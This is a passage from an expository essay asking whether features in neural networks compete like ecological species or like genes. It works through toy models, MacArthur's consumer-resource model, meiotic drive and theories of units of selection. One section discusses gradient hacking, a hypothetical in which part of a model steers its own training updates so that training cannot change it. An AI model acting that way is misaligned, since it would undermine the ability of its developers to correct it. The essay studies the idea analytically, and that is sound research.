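where s is the size of the output wave and c is a constant. Suppose one frequency starts at 1.1 and another at 1. When the first reaches 110, the second has reached only 10, so a lead of 10% has become a ratio of 11 to 1. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

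Early in training, the frequencies in one of these neurons grow independently, like runners in a race, although He and colleagues describe them as competing. Without the leader, a slower frequency would rank higher but grow no faster. When features compete for a shared resource, removing one lets the others grow more. In the one-dimensional example, feature B would reach full length if A were absent.

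Features in the same network can grow independently at first, then compete as the weights get larger. In the linear toy model, overlap hardly matters while the vectors are short, so each feature initially grows at a rate set by its own importance. Later, the longer vectors slow or reverse the growth of the vectors they overlap with. The modular addition equations likewise apply only while the network's output is small.

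Weight decay removes the frequencies that grow more slowly. He and colleagues held out a quarter of the sums for testing and found that all the frequencies in a neuron grew, at different speeds, while the network memorised its training data. Weight decay then pruned the weaker ones, and the network began to solve the held-out sums.

The two studies of modular addition are compatible because they measure different things. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* follows circles across the whole embedding, and most of them disappear. In the later study, each neuron keeps one frequency, but different neurons keep different ones, so all 11 frequencies survive somewhere in the network. The networks also differ in architecture, starting weights and strength of weight decay.

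A circle's starting signal also doesn't show whether it is in a race or a competition, since a head start helps in both. A better test would be to strengthen one circle at the start and watch the others. Their signals would follow the same paths as before in a race, but would grow more slowly or shrink sooner in a competition. The negative coefficients in the linear equation suggest that some circles do hold others back, but this is weaker evidence than such an experiment would give, because the coefficients come from a statistical fit to signals that all change together.

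Features can also share dimensions without holding back one another's learning. In Chen and colleagues' model, a network without superposition learns 1,024 features independently, the common ones first and the rare ones much later. When Chen and colleagues compressed the features into fewer dimensions along random directions, the network learned common and rare features at similar speeds. Its loss fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training, compared with a predicted t^(−0.09) without superposition for one of the distributions.

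The shared dimensions mixed the features' signals, so each trainable weight applied to both common and rare features. The narrow network eventually stopped at a higher loss than one with enough dimensions. Its embedding vectors were fixed, so training could not lengthen a feature's vector or drop a feature. The experiment therefore shows how overlap affects the speed of learning, but not how training divides capacity.

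### Sharing a neuron by accident

If features settle on neurons independently, two can settle on the same one. Lecomte et al. find in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that training then strengthens this accidental overlap. The causes they identify include noise in the neurons and regularisation (extra penalties on a network's weights or activations).

Features often end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when there are many spare neurons. Suppose each of 100 features settles on whichever of 1,000 neurons happens to have the largest starting weight for it. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so on average about five pairs will share one. The chance that no two features share a neuron is less than 1%.

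Whether two features keep sharing a neuron during training depends on how much error the sharing causes. If the features are never present together, the neuron can respond to both without mixing up their values, as long as other weights or the sign of its activation distinguish them. Separating them would then barely lower the loss, even if other neurons are free. If the features are often present together, they interfere, and moving one to an unused neuron lowers the loss.

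## The comparison with competition between species

In the linear toy model, the squared lengths of embedding vectors follow Lotka–Volterra equations, which also describe the sizes of competing populations. But these equations do not specify why one population slows another's growth, so features could follow them without competing in the way that species do.

Species can compete by using up something their rivals need, or by harming their rivals directly, for example with a poison. The article *Species competition* covers only the first kind. It defines competitors as things that grow by consuming the same finite supply, which is still broad enough to include rival technologies in a market.

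### How species compete

The standard model of competition for resources comes from the ecologist Robert MacArthur. In simplified units, with N_i for the population of animal species i and R_α for the amount of plant α, it is

dN_i/dt = N_i (Σ_α c_iα R_α − m_i)

dR_α/dt = R_α (1 − R_α/K_α − Σ_i c_iα N_i)

Here c_iα is the rate at which species i eats plant α, m_i is the food that each animal needs to maintain the population, and K_α is the amount of the plant when nothing eats it. The animals affect one another only through the plants.

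*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) gives an example with two animal species and two plants. Species 1 eats the plants at rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and species 2 at rates of 0.4 and 0.6. Every animal needs 1 unit of food. Without grazing, the plants reach amounts of 4.8 and 2.85.

If species 2 lives alone, it reduces the second plant to 0.34 but leaves 1.99 of the first. A few newly arrived animals of species 1 would each eat 0.5 × 1.99 + 0.3 × 0.34, or about 1.10 units. That is more than they need, so their numbers grow, which ecologists call invasion by a rare species. Species 2 can also invade when species 1 lives alone, so the two coexist, at populations of 0.39 and 1.15.

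If the plants respond quickly to grazing, the model reduces to the Lotka–Volterra equations. The competition coefficients in this example are 0.96 for species 1 and 0.87 for species 2. Niche overlap measures how far two species depend on the same resources, and Cui and colleagues define it as

ρ = √(α_12 α_21)

This gives 0.91 here. If both species ate the two plants in the same proportions, ρ would be 1. One coefficient would then normally be above 1 and the other below it, and one species would eliminate the other.

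The competitive exclusion principle extends this to larger communities: in general, no more species can coexist than there are resources. Armstrong and McGehee (1976) point out that the early proofs assumed growth rates linear in resource amounts. More general proofs cover only populations that settle at fixed sizes.

### Matching features to species

The most natural way to apply these ideas to the linear toy model is as follows.

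| Ecology | Linear toy model |
|---|---|
| Species | Feature |
| Population | Squared length of the embedding vector, n_i |
| Resource | The layer's dimensions |
| Niche overlap | Overlap between the directions of two vectors, cos²θ |
| Rare invader | Feature with a very short vector |
| Extinct species | Dropped feature |

Treating squared length as population works well while the vectors' directions stay fixed. A short vector grows or shrinks in proportion to its size, as a small population does, so the invasion test applies. In the earlier example of features A and B, with importances of 1 and 0.5, only A can invade when the vectors lie along the same line. B can invade only if the vectors are more than about 35 degrees apart (cos²θ below 2/3). The test predicts both exclusion and coexistence correctly.

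Treating dimensions as resources works less well. Suppose the features are equally important and their directions are fixed. A feature's growth rate is then proportional to

1 − Σ_j n_j cos²θ_ij

where the sum includes the feature itself. This is the strength still missing along the feature's direction, and it plays the part of uneaten food. In a plane, specifying the missing strength along every direction takes three numbers, so a layer with two dimensions offers three resources. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart can indeed coexist there, each with a squared length of 2/3. In m dimensions, the number of resources is m(m + 1)/2.

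The competitive exclusion principle therefore does not explain why a linear network keeps at most m features. That limit appears only because the vectors can also change direction. With the ReLU, two dimensions can hold five features arranged in a pentagon, more than even the limit of three.

Features that are rarely active together can share a dimension. This resembles coexistence between species that use different resources, except that the features in an antipodal pair use the same dimension. An owl and a hawk that hunt the same mice at different times still leave each other fewer mice, but a feature in an antipodal pair is not reduced by the other when it is active alone.

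### Harm to others

For equally important features, cos²θ matches the ecological definition of niche overlap exactly. But for features A and B along one line, the competition coefficients are 0.75 and 1.5, which gives a niche overlap of 1.06. In MacArthur's model, the overlap cannot exceed 1, because it is the cosine of the angle between two feeding patterns, with each plant suitably weighted.

The coefficient in the toy model goes above 1 because gradient descent adjusts each feature's vector to reduce the errors it causes in other features' readings as well as the errors in its own. B's coefficient of 1.5 is the sum of 0.5 for the error that A causes in B's reading and 1 for the error that B causes in A's. Both errors lead gradient descent to shorten B's vector. In MacArthur's model, by contrast, an animal's growth depends on how much food it finds, and its rivals' hunger has no effect.

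If each vector followed only the gradient of its own feature's error, A would not exclude B. Both coefficients would be 0.5, and the features would coexist with squared lengths of 2/3. The total loss would be 0.83, compared with 0.5 when A excludes B. So the exclusion of the weaker feature, which seems to fit ecology best, depends on the gradient from the other feature's error, which has no counterpart in MacArthur's model.

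Each feature's term in the loss also determines its target length and growth rate, whereas an animal's food requirement depends on its body. Doubling A's importance immediately raises B's competition coefficient from 1.5 to 2.5, although neither vector has changed.

### Other differences between features and species

A layer has the same m dimensions throughout training, however many features use them, whereas the plants in MacArthur's model shrink under grazing and grow back. This difference matters less than it seems to, because species also compete for things they do not eat. *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (Marsland, Cui and Mehta, 2019) includes a model in which plants compete for space, and each plant's growth slows as the free area shrinks. Use also does not change the supply of some resources. An ecology textbook from Macmillan gives the example of sunlight, which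 reaches the Earth at the same rate however much of it plants absorb.

Features can also turn away from one another within a single training run. For two equally important features in a layer with at least two dimensions, the angle between their vectors changes at the rate

dθ/dt = 2I(n_1 + n_2) sin 2θ

Long vectors turn faster than short ones, so the features move apart just as their overlap begins to limit their growth. Competing species can also come to overlap less. *What can ecosystems learn?* (Power, Watson and colleagues, 2015) describes how natural selection can make competitors less alike, but this takes many generations and requires heritable differences. Individual animals can switch to other food more quickly, although their bodies limit what they can eat.

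Competition coefficients measured early in training may be wrong later because the vectors change direction. In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) tested ecological measures on image classifiers that learned one task after another. Before training on the second task, they scored how well the network's existing representation supported that task. Across 20 ordered pairs of tasks, higher scores were associated with less forgetting of the first task (the correlation between score and forgetting was −0.79).

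Measures of individual features predicted forgetting less well than measures of whole tasks. Lotka–Volterra equations with fixed coefficients failed, possibly because the features' vectors change direction. The experiment gives more support to an ecological description of whole tasks than to one of individual features. However, a measure of how well old features suit a new task could predict forgetting without ecological assumptions.

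A nearly vanished feature can recover, as a rare species can. A species goes extinct when its population falls below one individual, but a feature's vector can recover from any length above zero, though it takes longer if the vector is shorter. Suppose feature A has excluded feature B, and a researcher deletes A's vector. B's squared length then takes about 1.2 units of training time to grow from 0.001 to 0.1, or about 6.4 units if it starts at one trillionth.

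An extinct species can return only if animals arrive from elsewhere, but in some networks a signal can return even from exactly zero, as circles did in the modular addition experiments. Recovery is not guaranteed in every network. In the ReLU toy model, if a dropped feature has a negative bias, its own error produces no gradient that could lengthen its vector.

### A function that a whole community minimises

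A more basic objection to the ecological comparison is that features all serve one objective, while each species simply feeds and reproduces. The best reply comes from MacArthur (1969), who showed in *Species Packing, and What Competition Minimizes* that species competing for renewing resources can together minimise a single function of their populations.

His derivation assumes that the plants respond much faster than the animals. Each plant then stays at the level where its growth balances grazing:

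R_α = K_α (1 − Σ_j c_jα N_j)

Putting this into the animals' equation removes the plants from it and leaves only the populations. Now consider the function

Q = ½ Σ_α K_α (1 − Σ_j c_jα N_j)² + Σ_j m_j N_j

In the first sum, each bracket is the gap between a plant's maximum growth rate, which is 1 in these units, and the rate at which the animals eat it. The second sum is the food that the animals need to maintain their numbers. Differentiating Q with respect to N_i gives m_i − Σ_α c_iα R_α, which is the growth rate per animal with its sign reversed. The populations therefore follow

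dN_i/dt = −N_i ∂Q/∂N_i

A population grows when its growth would lower Q and shrinks when its growth would raise Q. The community therefore moves towards lower Q until every surviving population is steady and no absent species could invade.

The example with two animals and two plants shows the result.

| Community | Q |
|---|---|
| No animals | 3.83 |
| Species 1 alone | 2.08 |
| Species 2 alone | 1.90 |
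| Both species | 1.88 |

Marsland and colleagues found that the first sum in the original formula should leave out any plant that the animals have driven to extinction, which MacArthur had overlooked. They also restated the principle in terms of the resources. Among the states in which no species could still grow, the final state is the one where the resources are closest to their ungrazed levels.

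The growth equation of the linear toy model has the same form when the vectors' directions are fixed, with four times the loss in place of Q. The fact that the whole system minimises a single function therefore does not by itself rule out an ecological interpretation.

### When such a function exists

MacArthur's function exists because species affect one another symmetrically. Adding an animal of species 1 slows the growth of species 2 by as much as adding one of species 2 slows the growth of species 1. The effects are symmetric in his model because animals reduce each plant in proportion to the benefit they get from it.

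Marsland and colleagues require only that the effects be equal in some choice of units, since counting individuals would treat an elephant and a mouse as equal amounts. In the toy model, the competition coefficients are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B, but multiplying each by the feature's growth rate (8 for A and 4 for B) gives 6 in both cases.

*Niche overlap and Hopfield-like interactions in generalised random Lotka-Volterra systems*, by Rozas Garcia, Crumpton and Galla (2023), describes the same condition in a model where species compete more strongly the more traits they share. If every species interacts with every other, the effects are symmetric and a function exists that never increases over time. In other versions of the model, one species can affect another without being affected in return, which breaks the symmetry.

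Many ecosystems are not symmetric. One microbe may release a waste product that feeds another and get nothing back. Plants that need several nutrients also take up those that do not currently limit their growth, which deprives other species without making the plants grow faster. Marsland and colleagues showed that adding predators to MacArthur's model preserves the symmetry only if a species that needs more food to produce each animal is also proportionally more nutritious to its predators. MacArthur had thought the symmetry would hold without this assumption.

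### Data points as species

The link between competition and optimisation can also be used in the other direction, to turn a machine-learning problem into an ecosystem. *Machine Learning as Ecology* (Howell, Cui and colleagues, 2019) does this for the support vector machine, which separates two classes of data with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest points. These points, called support vectors, determine the boundary, and removing the other points would not change it.

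Training gives each data point i a weight a_i, which is zero unless the point is a support vector. Howell and colleagues show that the best weights are the final populations in the equations

da_i/dt = a_i [1 + λt_i − Σ_j t_i t_j K(x_i, x_j) a_j]

dλ/dt = −Σ_i a_i t_i

Here t_i is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. K(x_i, x_j) measures the similarity of two points and corresponds to niche overlap. The quantity λ acts as an environmental factor that changes until the two classes have equal total weight.

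When the similarity measure is positive, points in the same class compete and points in different classes help each other. Both effects are stronger between similar points. The points most likely to survive are therefore those near the boundary with the other class, and all the others go extinct.

Howell and colleagues used this interpretation to design a faster method for data that arrives one point at a time. The method calculates whether each new point could invade the existing community of support vectors. If so, it recalculates the weights. Otherwise, it discards the point. On images of handwritten fours and nines, the method was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for a support vector machine trained on all the data at once. Some errors arise because the method discards points early that might have survived after a later invasion.

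The ecological interpretation was useful here even though data points do not feed, reproduce or die. This example shows that ecological equations can solve a problem whose objective someone chose in advance, so finding such equations in a neural network is not enough to show that its features compete as species do.

### Cycles and chaos

An ecosystem with asymmetric competition may never settle. Suppose species 1 displaces species 2, species 2 displaces species 3, and species 3 displaces species 1. In each pair, the winner has a competition coefficient of 0.5 and the loser has a coefficient of 2. Dominance then passes repeatedly from one species to the next, and each species stays dominant for longer than the last. *Heteroclinic networks in an ensemble of generalized Lotka-Volterra elements* (2025) calls this kind of behaviour winnerless competition.

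No change of units makes the competition coefficients of these three species symmetric. If they were symmetric, their product would be the same in both directions round the circle. The product is 0.125 in one direction and 8 in the other, and a change of units doesn't alter either value.

Larger communities can become chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting populations lead to very different outcomes. Blumenthal, Rocks and Mehta (2023), in *Phase transition to chaos in complex ecosystems with non-reciprocal species-resource interactions*, changed MacArthur's model so that the benefit a species gets from a resource can differ from its effect on that resource. They drew both sets of numbers at random and varied the correlation between them. When the two were identical, the populations always settled. In very large communities, chaos set in once the correlation fell below

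√(surviving species / surviving resources)

If 49 species and 100 resources survive, for example, the threshold is 0.7.

Gradient flow on a fixed loss cannot cycle or become chaotic. The loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of its squared slopes with respect to the weights, so it keeps falling until every slope is zero. A cycle would have to return the weights to an earlier state, where the loss was higher. The linear toy model therefore corresponds only to ecosystems that settle.

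Ordinary training takes finite steps and can oscillate for reasons unrelated to ecology. If the loss is w² and the step size is 1, gradient descent changes w to −w at every step and never settles. Oscillations in a real training run would therefore not show that features interact asymmetrically. A better test would repeat the run with much smaller steps on the full dataset, which should remove oscillations of this kind.

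Ecosystems with asymmetric interactions can still be stable, so the absence of cycles and chaos among features is also not evidence against the comparison with ecology. In *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems*, Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou (2026) compared resources that renew themselves, such as plants, with resources that arrive from outside, such as nutrients pumped into a tank of microbes. As interactions became less symmetric, ecosystems with self-renewing resources went from stable to chaotic. Ecosystems supplied from outside stayed stable over a wider range of asymmetry, and when they lost stability, they went to unbounded growth without a chaotic phase.

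### Where the function comes from

Even in a symmetric ecosystem, MacArthur's function Q has a different origin from a loss. Births and deaths determine how the populations change, and Q is derived from the algebra afterwards. Nothing in the ecosystem calculates Q. In a network, someone chooses the loss before training, and gradient descent calculates its slopes to adjust each weight.

Features that responded only to their own errors would illustrate the ecological case. In one dimension, features A and B would then together minimise

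½(n_A² + n_B² + n_A n_B) − n_A − n_B

This function is lowest when both squared lengths are 2/3. The network's loss there is 0.83, although it could be as low as 0.5. The features would minimise a single function, as MacArthur's species do, but it would be the wrong function for the network's task.

For species, symmetry depends on how they happen to feed, which ecologists can check by measuring feeding and growth rates, but for features under gradient flow it follows from the existence of the loss, whatever the loss is. Power and colleagues draw a similar contrast between ecosystems and supervised learning, in which an error signal directs every change. An ecosystem has no such target unless selection acts on whole communities. If a species evolves a new diet, births and deaths change, and Q changes with them or ceases to exist, whereas if an engineer changes the loss, the features' growth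 rates change to match it.

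## The comparison with competition between genes

A gene can become more common while the organisms that carry it leave fewer offspring. If features competed as genes do, a feature could gain capacity even when this made the network worse.

### Competition for frequency

Alleles are alternative versions of a gene at the same place in the genome. A chromosome can carry only one allele at that place, so the allele frequencies in a population add up to 1. One allele's frequency can rise only if another's falls, much as one feature in a saturated layer can gain capacity only if others lose it.

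But competition for frequency does not require scarcity. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the example of two bacterial strains that divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use. If they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, the faster strain makes up 89% of the bacteria after three hours. The slower strain has lost frequency, although its numbers have grown 64-fold and the faster strain has not slowed it. Early in training, the Fourier frequencies inside a neuron that learns modular addition likewise grow at different rates without slowing one another. A feature that loses capacity in a saturated layer, by contrast, has more interference relative to its own signal.

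### Meiotic drive

Animals and plants with two sets of chromosomes usually pass each of the two alleles of a gene to half their offspring. Some alleles reach more than half, which biologists call meiotic drive or segregation distortion. In house mice, for example, sperm with certain alleles seem to survive better than the same male's other sperm. Biologists call such alleles selfish genetic elements, meaning only that they increase their own transmission whether or not this helps the organism.

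Suppose a driving allele reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring, in both sexes, but lowers the carriers' fertility by 30%. While the allele is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. In a population of steady size, an ordinary pair leaves two offspring on average, so the number of carriers in the next generation for each carrier in this one is

2 × (share of offspring that inherit the allele) × (carrier's relative fertility)

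| Share of offspring that inherit the allele | Carrier's relative fertility | New carriers per carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 70% | 1.26 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.90 |

With fair transmission, the allele would lose 30% of its carriers every generation, but with drive the number grows by 26%, and the allele becomes ten times as common in about ten generations. It can spread as long as it lowers fertility by less than 44%.

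The outcome then depends on the fertility of animals with two copies. Drive gives the allele no advantage in these animals, because they have no other allele to pass on. If two copies do no more harm than one, the driving allele replaces the normal one, and every animal ends up with 30% lower fertility. If two copies cause sterility, the driving allele settles at a frequency of 65%, and the average animal's fertility falls to 44% of its original level.

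Lewontin describes several cases where selection on organisms limits a driving allele in this way. In mice, selection also acts at a third level, on populations, because a small population can lose the normal allele by chance. If two copies of the driving allele cause sterility, that population then dies out.

### What natural selection requires

Lewontin reduces natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents' contributions to later generations must correlate with those of their offspring. These conditions don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so molecules, cells and whole populations can meet them as well as organisms, and anything that does is a candidate for a unit of selection.

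The third condition is slightly too strong because it requires fitness to be heritable, when only the trait has to be. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population where tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then.

Godfrey-Smith also considers a population where no one reproduces, and individuals of type B die of disease faster than those of type A. Type A becomes more common through deaths alone. He thinks it largely right to treat such culling as a part of natural selection that is not sufficient by itself.

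Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaces the yes-or-no test with scales of degree. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the main ones in a set of reviews published under the book's title (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). They include how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much individuals vary, how strongly they compete to reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes with their traits, and how much reproductive success depends on an individual's own character. The cells of a human body score low on the last scale, because whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends mostly on whether it is in the ovaries or testes.

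Godfrey-Smith also defines reproduction broadly. He counts a retrovirus as reproducing when an infected cell builds new viruses, even though the retrovirus contributes none of their material. The new stems that an aspen grove sends up from its roots count too, if they differ from one another and pass on their differences. He still needs to know which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and another begins.

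### Features in a single training run

Features in one training run meet the condition of variation but not the others.

| Condition | Alleles in a population | Features in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Alleles differ in their effects | Features differ in importance, activation probability and starting vector |
| Heredity | A copy resembles the original | The same vector continues from step to step |
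| Differences in reproduction | Some alleles leave more copies | No feature leaves copies |
| Separate transmission | Possible through drive | None |

A feature's embedding vector changes slightly between steps 1,000 and 1,001 of training, but it does not reproduce. If an engineer saves a copy of the network, the copy contains every feature exactly once, so a feature with a whole dimension gets no more copies than a feature with a tenth of a dimension.

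Godfrey-Smith's graded account does not close this gap. Features would score well on two of its scales, because they vary and small changes to their vectors usually change the loss smoothly. But its scale for competition measures competition to reproduce, whereas features compete for capacity. Its scale for the fidelity of heredity does not apply to features, because they have no parents and offspring to compare.

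Growth might seem to fill the gap. Write x_i for feature i's share of the total squared length, n_i/Σ_j n_j, and g_i for the growth rate of n_i divided by n_i. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (g_i − Σ_j x_j g_j)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how the frequencies of competing types change. A feature's share rises when its vector grows faster than average. But the equation follows from the definition of a share, so it holds for any set of growing quantities, such as the balances of two bank accounts with different interest rates.

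To read the equation biologically, we would have to treat each small piece of a vector's squared length as an individual, and growth as the birth of new pieces. But these pieces have no boundaries, and none descends from another. They also can't differ from one another, because the whole vector turns together. A new aspen stem, by contrast, can carry a mutation that the older stems lack.

### Persistence without reproduction

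Some philosophers and biologists would reply that reproduction is the wrong test. *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (Bouchard, 2008) proposes assessing fitness by how long lineages persist, partly because counting offspring works poorly for clonal plants and colonial organisms. Dennett's review also faults Godfrey-Smith for paying too little attention to the gradient between leaving more copies and lasting longer. If persistence is the measure of fitness, a feature that keeps its vector is fitter than one whose vector shrinks to zero.

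*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) develops the idea furthest and applies it to neural networks. It starts with a lock with 23 letter wheels, which someone spins at random once per second to find a particular phrase. The expected wait is about 10²⁵ years if all the wheels must come up right together, but ten minutes at most if each correct letter stays in place. The gain comes from keeping partial successes and doesn't require a population, since it occurs with a single lock.

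Arthur concludes that any entity undergoes cumulative selection if its properties vary randomly, some of its states persist longer than others, and the variation is slow enough not to destroy earlier gains. He excludes sieves because they filter existing variation without creating more. For example, if someone pours beads through finer and finer meshes, only the smallest reach the bottom, but no new kinds of bead appear.

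His example from machine learning is a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on a random sample of the data. Large losses tend to produce large changes to the weights, so states with a low loss last longer. The entity in this example is the whole network, and the properties under selection are its weights. Even if we fully accept the argument, it implies only that the network adapts, not that its features are rivals with their own fitness.

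The argument has a further problem when applied to single features, because near the end of training a dropped feature persists just as well as a represented one. In the linear toy model, a feature vector of exactly zero length stays at zero, however useful the feature would be. We can call the represented feature fitter only if we measure fitness by the persistence of length, and we would choose that measure because we already know which features the network uses.

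The requirement of random variation is also hard to apply to features. Gradient flow on the average loss has no randomness once the starting weights are set, yet features still gain and lose capacity under it. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, but he notes that selection may explain less when variation is already directed towards what is useful. In gradient descent, nearly all the useful change comes from the direction of the step, rather than from trying random changes and keeping the ones that last.

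Features do undergo selection if the word means only that training starts with many candidate features and ends with fewer, and that a feature's properties help determine whether it remains. In that sense, "survival of the fittest" is a fair description of the circles in modular addition.

Features can persist, but they do not multiply as genes do, and multiplication gives natural selection much of its power. A feature has only one vector, however long that vector is. A successful gene has many copies, which give it more chances to improve. If a useful mutation occurs in one copy in a thousand per generation, a gene with a single copy waits about a thousand generations for it, while a gene with a thousand copies can expect one every generation.

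Persistence also does not give a feature independent fitness, meaning a rate of growth or copying that does not reduce to the part's contribution to the whole. In the linear toy model with fixed angles, a feature's growth rate is exactly four times its marginal loss reduction. A driving allele spreads because its transmission and its effect on the organism are separate quantities, 90% and −30% in the example. A feature under gradient flow has no such separate transmission rate. Its growth depends on its marginal loss reduction, and its changes never raise the loss.

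### Two directions for one feature

A network might represent the same feature twice, which looks more like gene copying, but the two representations count as separate copies only if they are in different parts of the network. If both directions lie in the same layer and always carry the same value, their vectors add up to one vector, so the layer has a single direction for the feature.

Suppose two parallel layers each have a vector for French text, with squared lengths n_1 and n_2, and the network adds their readings. Without other features, and in the linear setting used before, the loss is I(1 − n_1 − n_2)². Each vector slows the other's growth by removing error that the other would otherwise have removed. The vectors grow as those of two equally important features in one dimension do, so the ratio of their lengths stays constant, and they behave rather like two alleles with equal fitness.

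Both directions respond to French because the training data contains French, not because one came from the other. On Godfrey-Smith's account, reproduction requires an existing individual to help produce the new one, so the similarity between these directions does not count as reproduction.

One direction could play such a role if later layers learned from its output. Shared errors would help to show whether they had. If the first direction also responds to English text about Paris, and a later direction acquires the same mistake, it may have come from the first. Repeating the training with the first direction deleted would show whether the later one still makes the mistake. Even if the mistake was passed on, the process might be closer to Godfrey-Smith's example of prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on only its shape to a protein that already exists,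 and he finds it very doubtful that this counts as reproduction.

### A population of copied networks

Features do acquire the missing properties if the training procedure copies whole networks. For example, there might be 100 linear toy models with two dimensions each, and four features A, B, C and D with importances 3, 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each model represents two of the features perfectly and drops the others, so its loss is the sum of the importances of the features it drops. In every round, the procedure deletes the 50 models with the highest loss and copies each of the others once. Random mutations occasionally change a model's weights.

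At first no model represents A. Ninety represent B and D, and ten represent C and D. Then a mutation in one of those ten replaces D with A.

| Features represented | Loss | Start | After 1 round | After 6 rounds | After 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 3.8 | 90 | 98 | 36 | 0 |
| C and D | 4.0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 64 | 100 |

In a population of models that are copied, each feature has a frequency, which is the proportion of models that represent it. Features are inherited, because a copy represents the same features as its parent. Models with different features also leave different numbers of copies. The models therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, with features as the heritable traits.

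Feature C falls from 10% of the models to 2% and then rises to 100%, although B is more important. C spreads only because it happened to be in the model where A appeared. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. C will remain in every model until another mutation replaces it with B, which would lower the loss from 1.1 to 0.9.

Gradient descent would not keep C for this reason. It calculates a separate change for every weight, so in each model the more important B would displace C, provided B's vector was not exactly zero. The copying procedure compares only the models' total losses, so it never evaluates B and C separately.

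Philosophers of biology distinguish two meanings of "unit of selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a replicator as something that gets copied, and an interactor as something that interacts as a whole with its environment and so affects which copies are made. In this population, the model is the interactor because the procedure evaluates it by its loss. Features pass from model to model as genes do, but always together with the other features in their model.

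Training many networks separately does not produce such a population. In the repeated runs of Guo and colleagues and of the modular addition study, we can count how often a feature or circle appears across runs, but there is no heredity because no run descends from another.

A procedure that combined models could even produce something like meiotic drive. Suppose each pair of parent models produces two new models, which both take each feature's vector from whichever parent has the longer one. A vector with a squared length of 1.5 is too long, and adds 0.25 to the loss if its feature has importance 1. But both new models inherit it whenever the other parent's vector for that feature is shorter. While the vector is rare, it spreads as long as models that carry it become parents more than half as often as other models. Longer vectors would then be passed on more often even though they made the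 networks worse.

Whether features can compete like genes depends on the training procedure. The toy-model experiments on capacity trained individual networks with gradient descent, which neither copies features nor transmits them separately.

### Genetic comparisons for trained networks

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have compared trained networks with genomes, but mostly to ask whether part of a model could influence its own training updates so that training fails to change that part. This hypothetical problem is called gradient hacking. Meiotic drive is an obvious biological parallel, because it involves a gene getting around the process that normally keeps it working for the whole organism.

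In one suggested form of gradient hacking, a circuit (a group of weights that carry out a computation together) survives because disturbing it would raise the loss. This is a weak parallel to drive, because such a circuit contributes to the network's performance, at least as the network stands, whereas a driving allele spreads despite the harm it does. A closer parallel would be a circuit that grew even as it made the training loss rise.

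The comparison is also imperfect because, as its proponents acknowledge, gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, the shuffling of genes between chromosomes in sexual reproduction. Recombination separates alleles from their neighbours, so over many generations each one succeeds or fails alongside many different alleles. In the copied population, recombination could have brought A and B together and stopped C from benefiting from its neighbours' success.

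A related argument treats an organism as a coalition of replicators whose interests only partly coincide. Chance can outweigh selection when differences in fitness are small, especially in small populations, so slightly harmful parts can persist. In a population of 100 models copied partly at random, a feature that changed a model's expected number of copies by much less than 1% would spread or disappear mostly by luck. The argument is meant to apply eventually to circuits in language models, but so far it relies on populations that reproduce. Neither this argument nor the one about gradient hacking covers features that compete for a layer's dimensions.

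*Design for an Individual* (2022) reverses the comparison, using neural networks to explain how separate organisms evolved into parts of larger ones, as when single cells gave rise to animals. In such a transition, the parts become able to reproduce only as part of the whole. This is puzzling because natural selection had favoured whatever helped them reproduce on their own. The paper proposes that relationships between the parts become organised in much the same way as connections in an unsupervised neural network. The same puzzle does not arise for features trained by gradient descent on a single loss function, because they have no history of selection for independent reproduction.

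## The case for a single arbiter

The absence of reproduction among features does not explain what divides a layer's capacity between them. One answer is that the loss acts as a single arbiter, meaning one objective that sets every feature's share by that feature's effect on the whole. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every feature's embedding vector changes only in response to the gradient of one loss.
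2. That gradient measures how the feature affects the network's total loss.
3. A feature therefore has no independent fitness, because its rate of growth reduces to its contribution to the whole.
4. Training therefore allocates capacity among features and does not select among parts with fitnesses of their own.

### Each feature's part in lowering the loss

Under gradient flow, each embedding vector changes at the rate −∂L/∂W_i, where ∂L/∂W_i lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of W_i. Multiplying each slope by the rate at which its entry changes, and adding up the results, gives the rate at which the loss changes:

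dL/dt = Σ_i (∂L/∂W_i) · (dW_i/dt) = −Σ_i ‖∂L/∂W_i‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so every term in the last sum is a square and cannot be negative. Each feature's own change therefore lowers the loss or leaves it the same. If the model has biases, they add squared terms of the same kind.

For example, suppose features A and B, with importances of 1 and 0.5, lie along one dimension in the linear toy model, with squared lengths of 0.8 and 0.1. A's vector is getting longer, which lowers the loss at a rate of 0.2. B is losing, and the shortening of its vector also lowers the loss, at a rate of 0.036.

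As B's vector shortens, the error in B's reading grows at a rate of 0.06, while the error that B causes in A's reading falls at a rate of 0.096. The total error therefore falls at a rate of 0.036. If B's vector responded only to the error in B's own reading, it would get longer.

A vector that behaved like a driving allele would keep growing even though its growth raised the loss. Its term in the sum would then have the wrong sign, which cannot happen under gradient flow.

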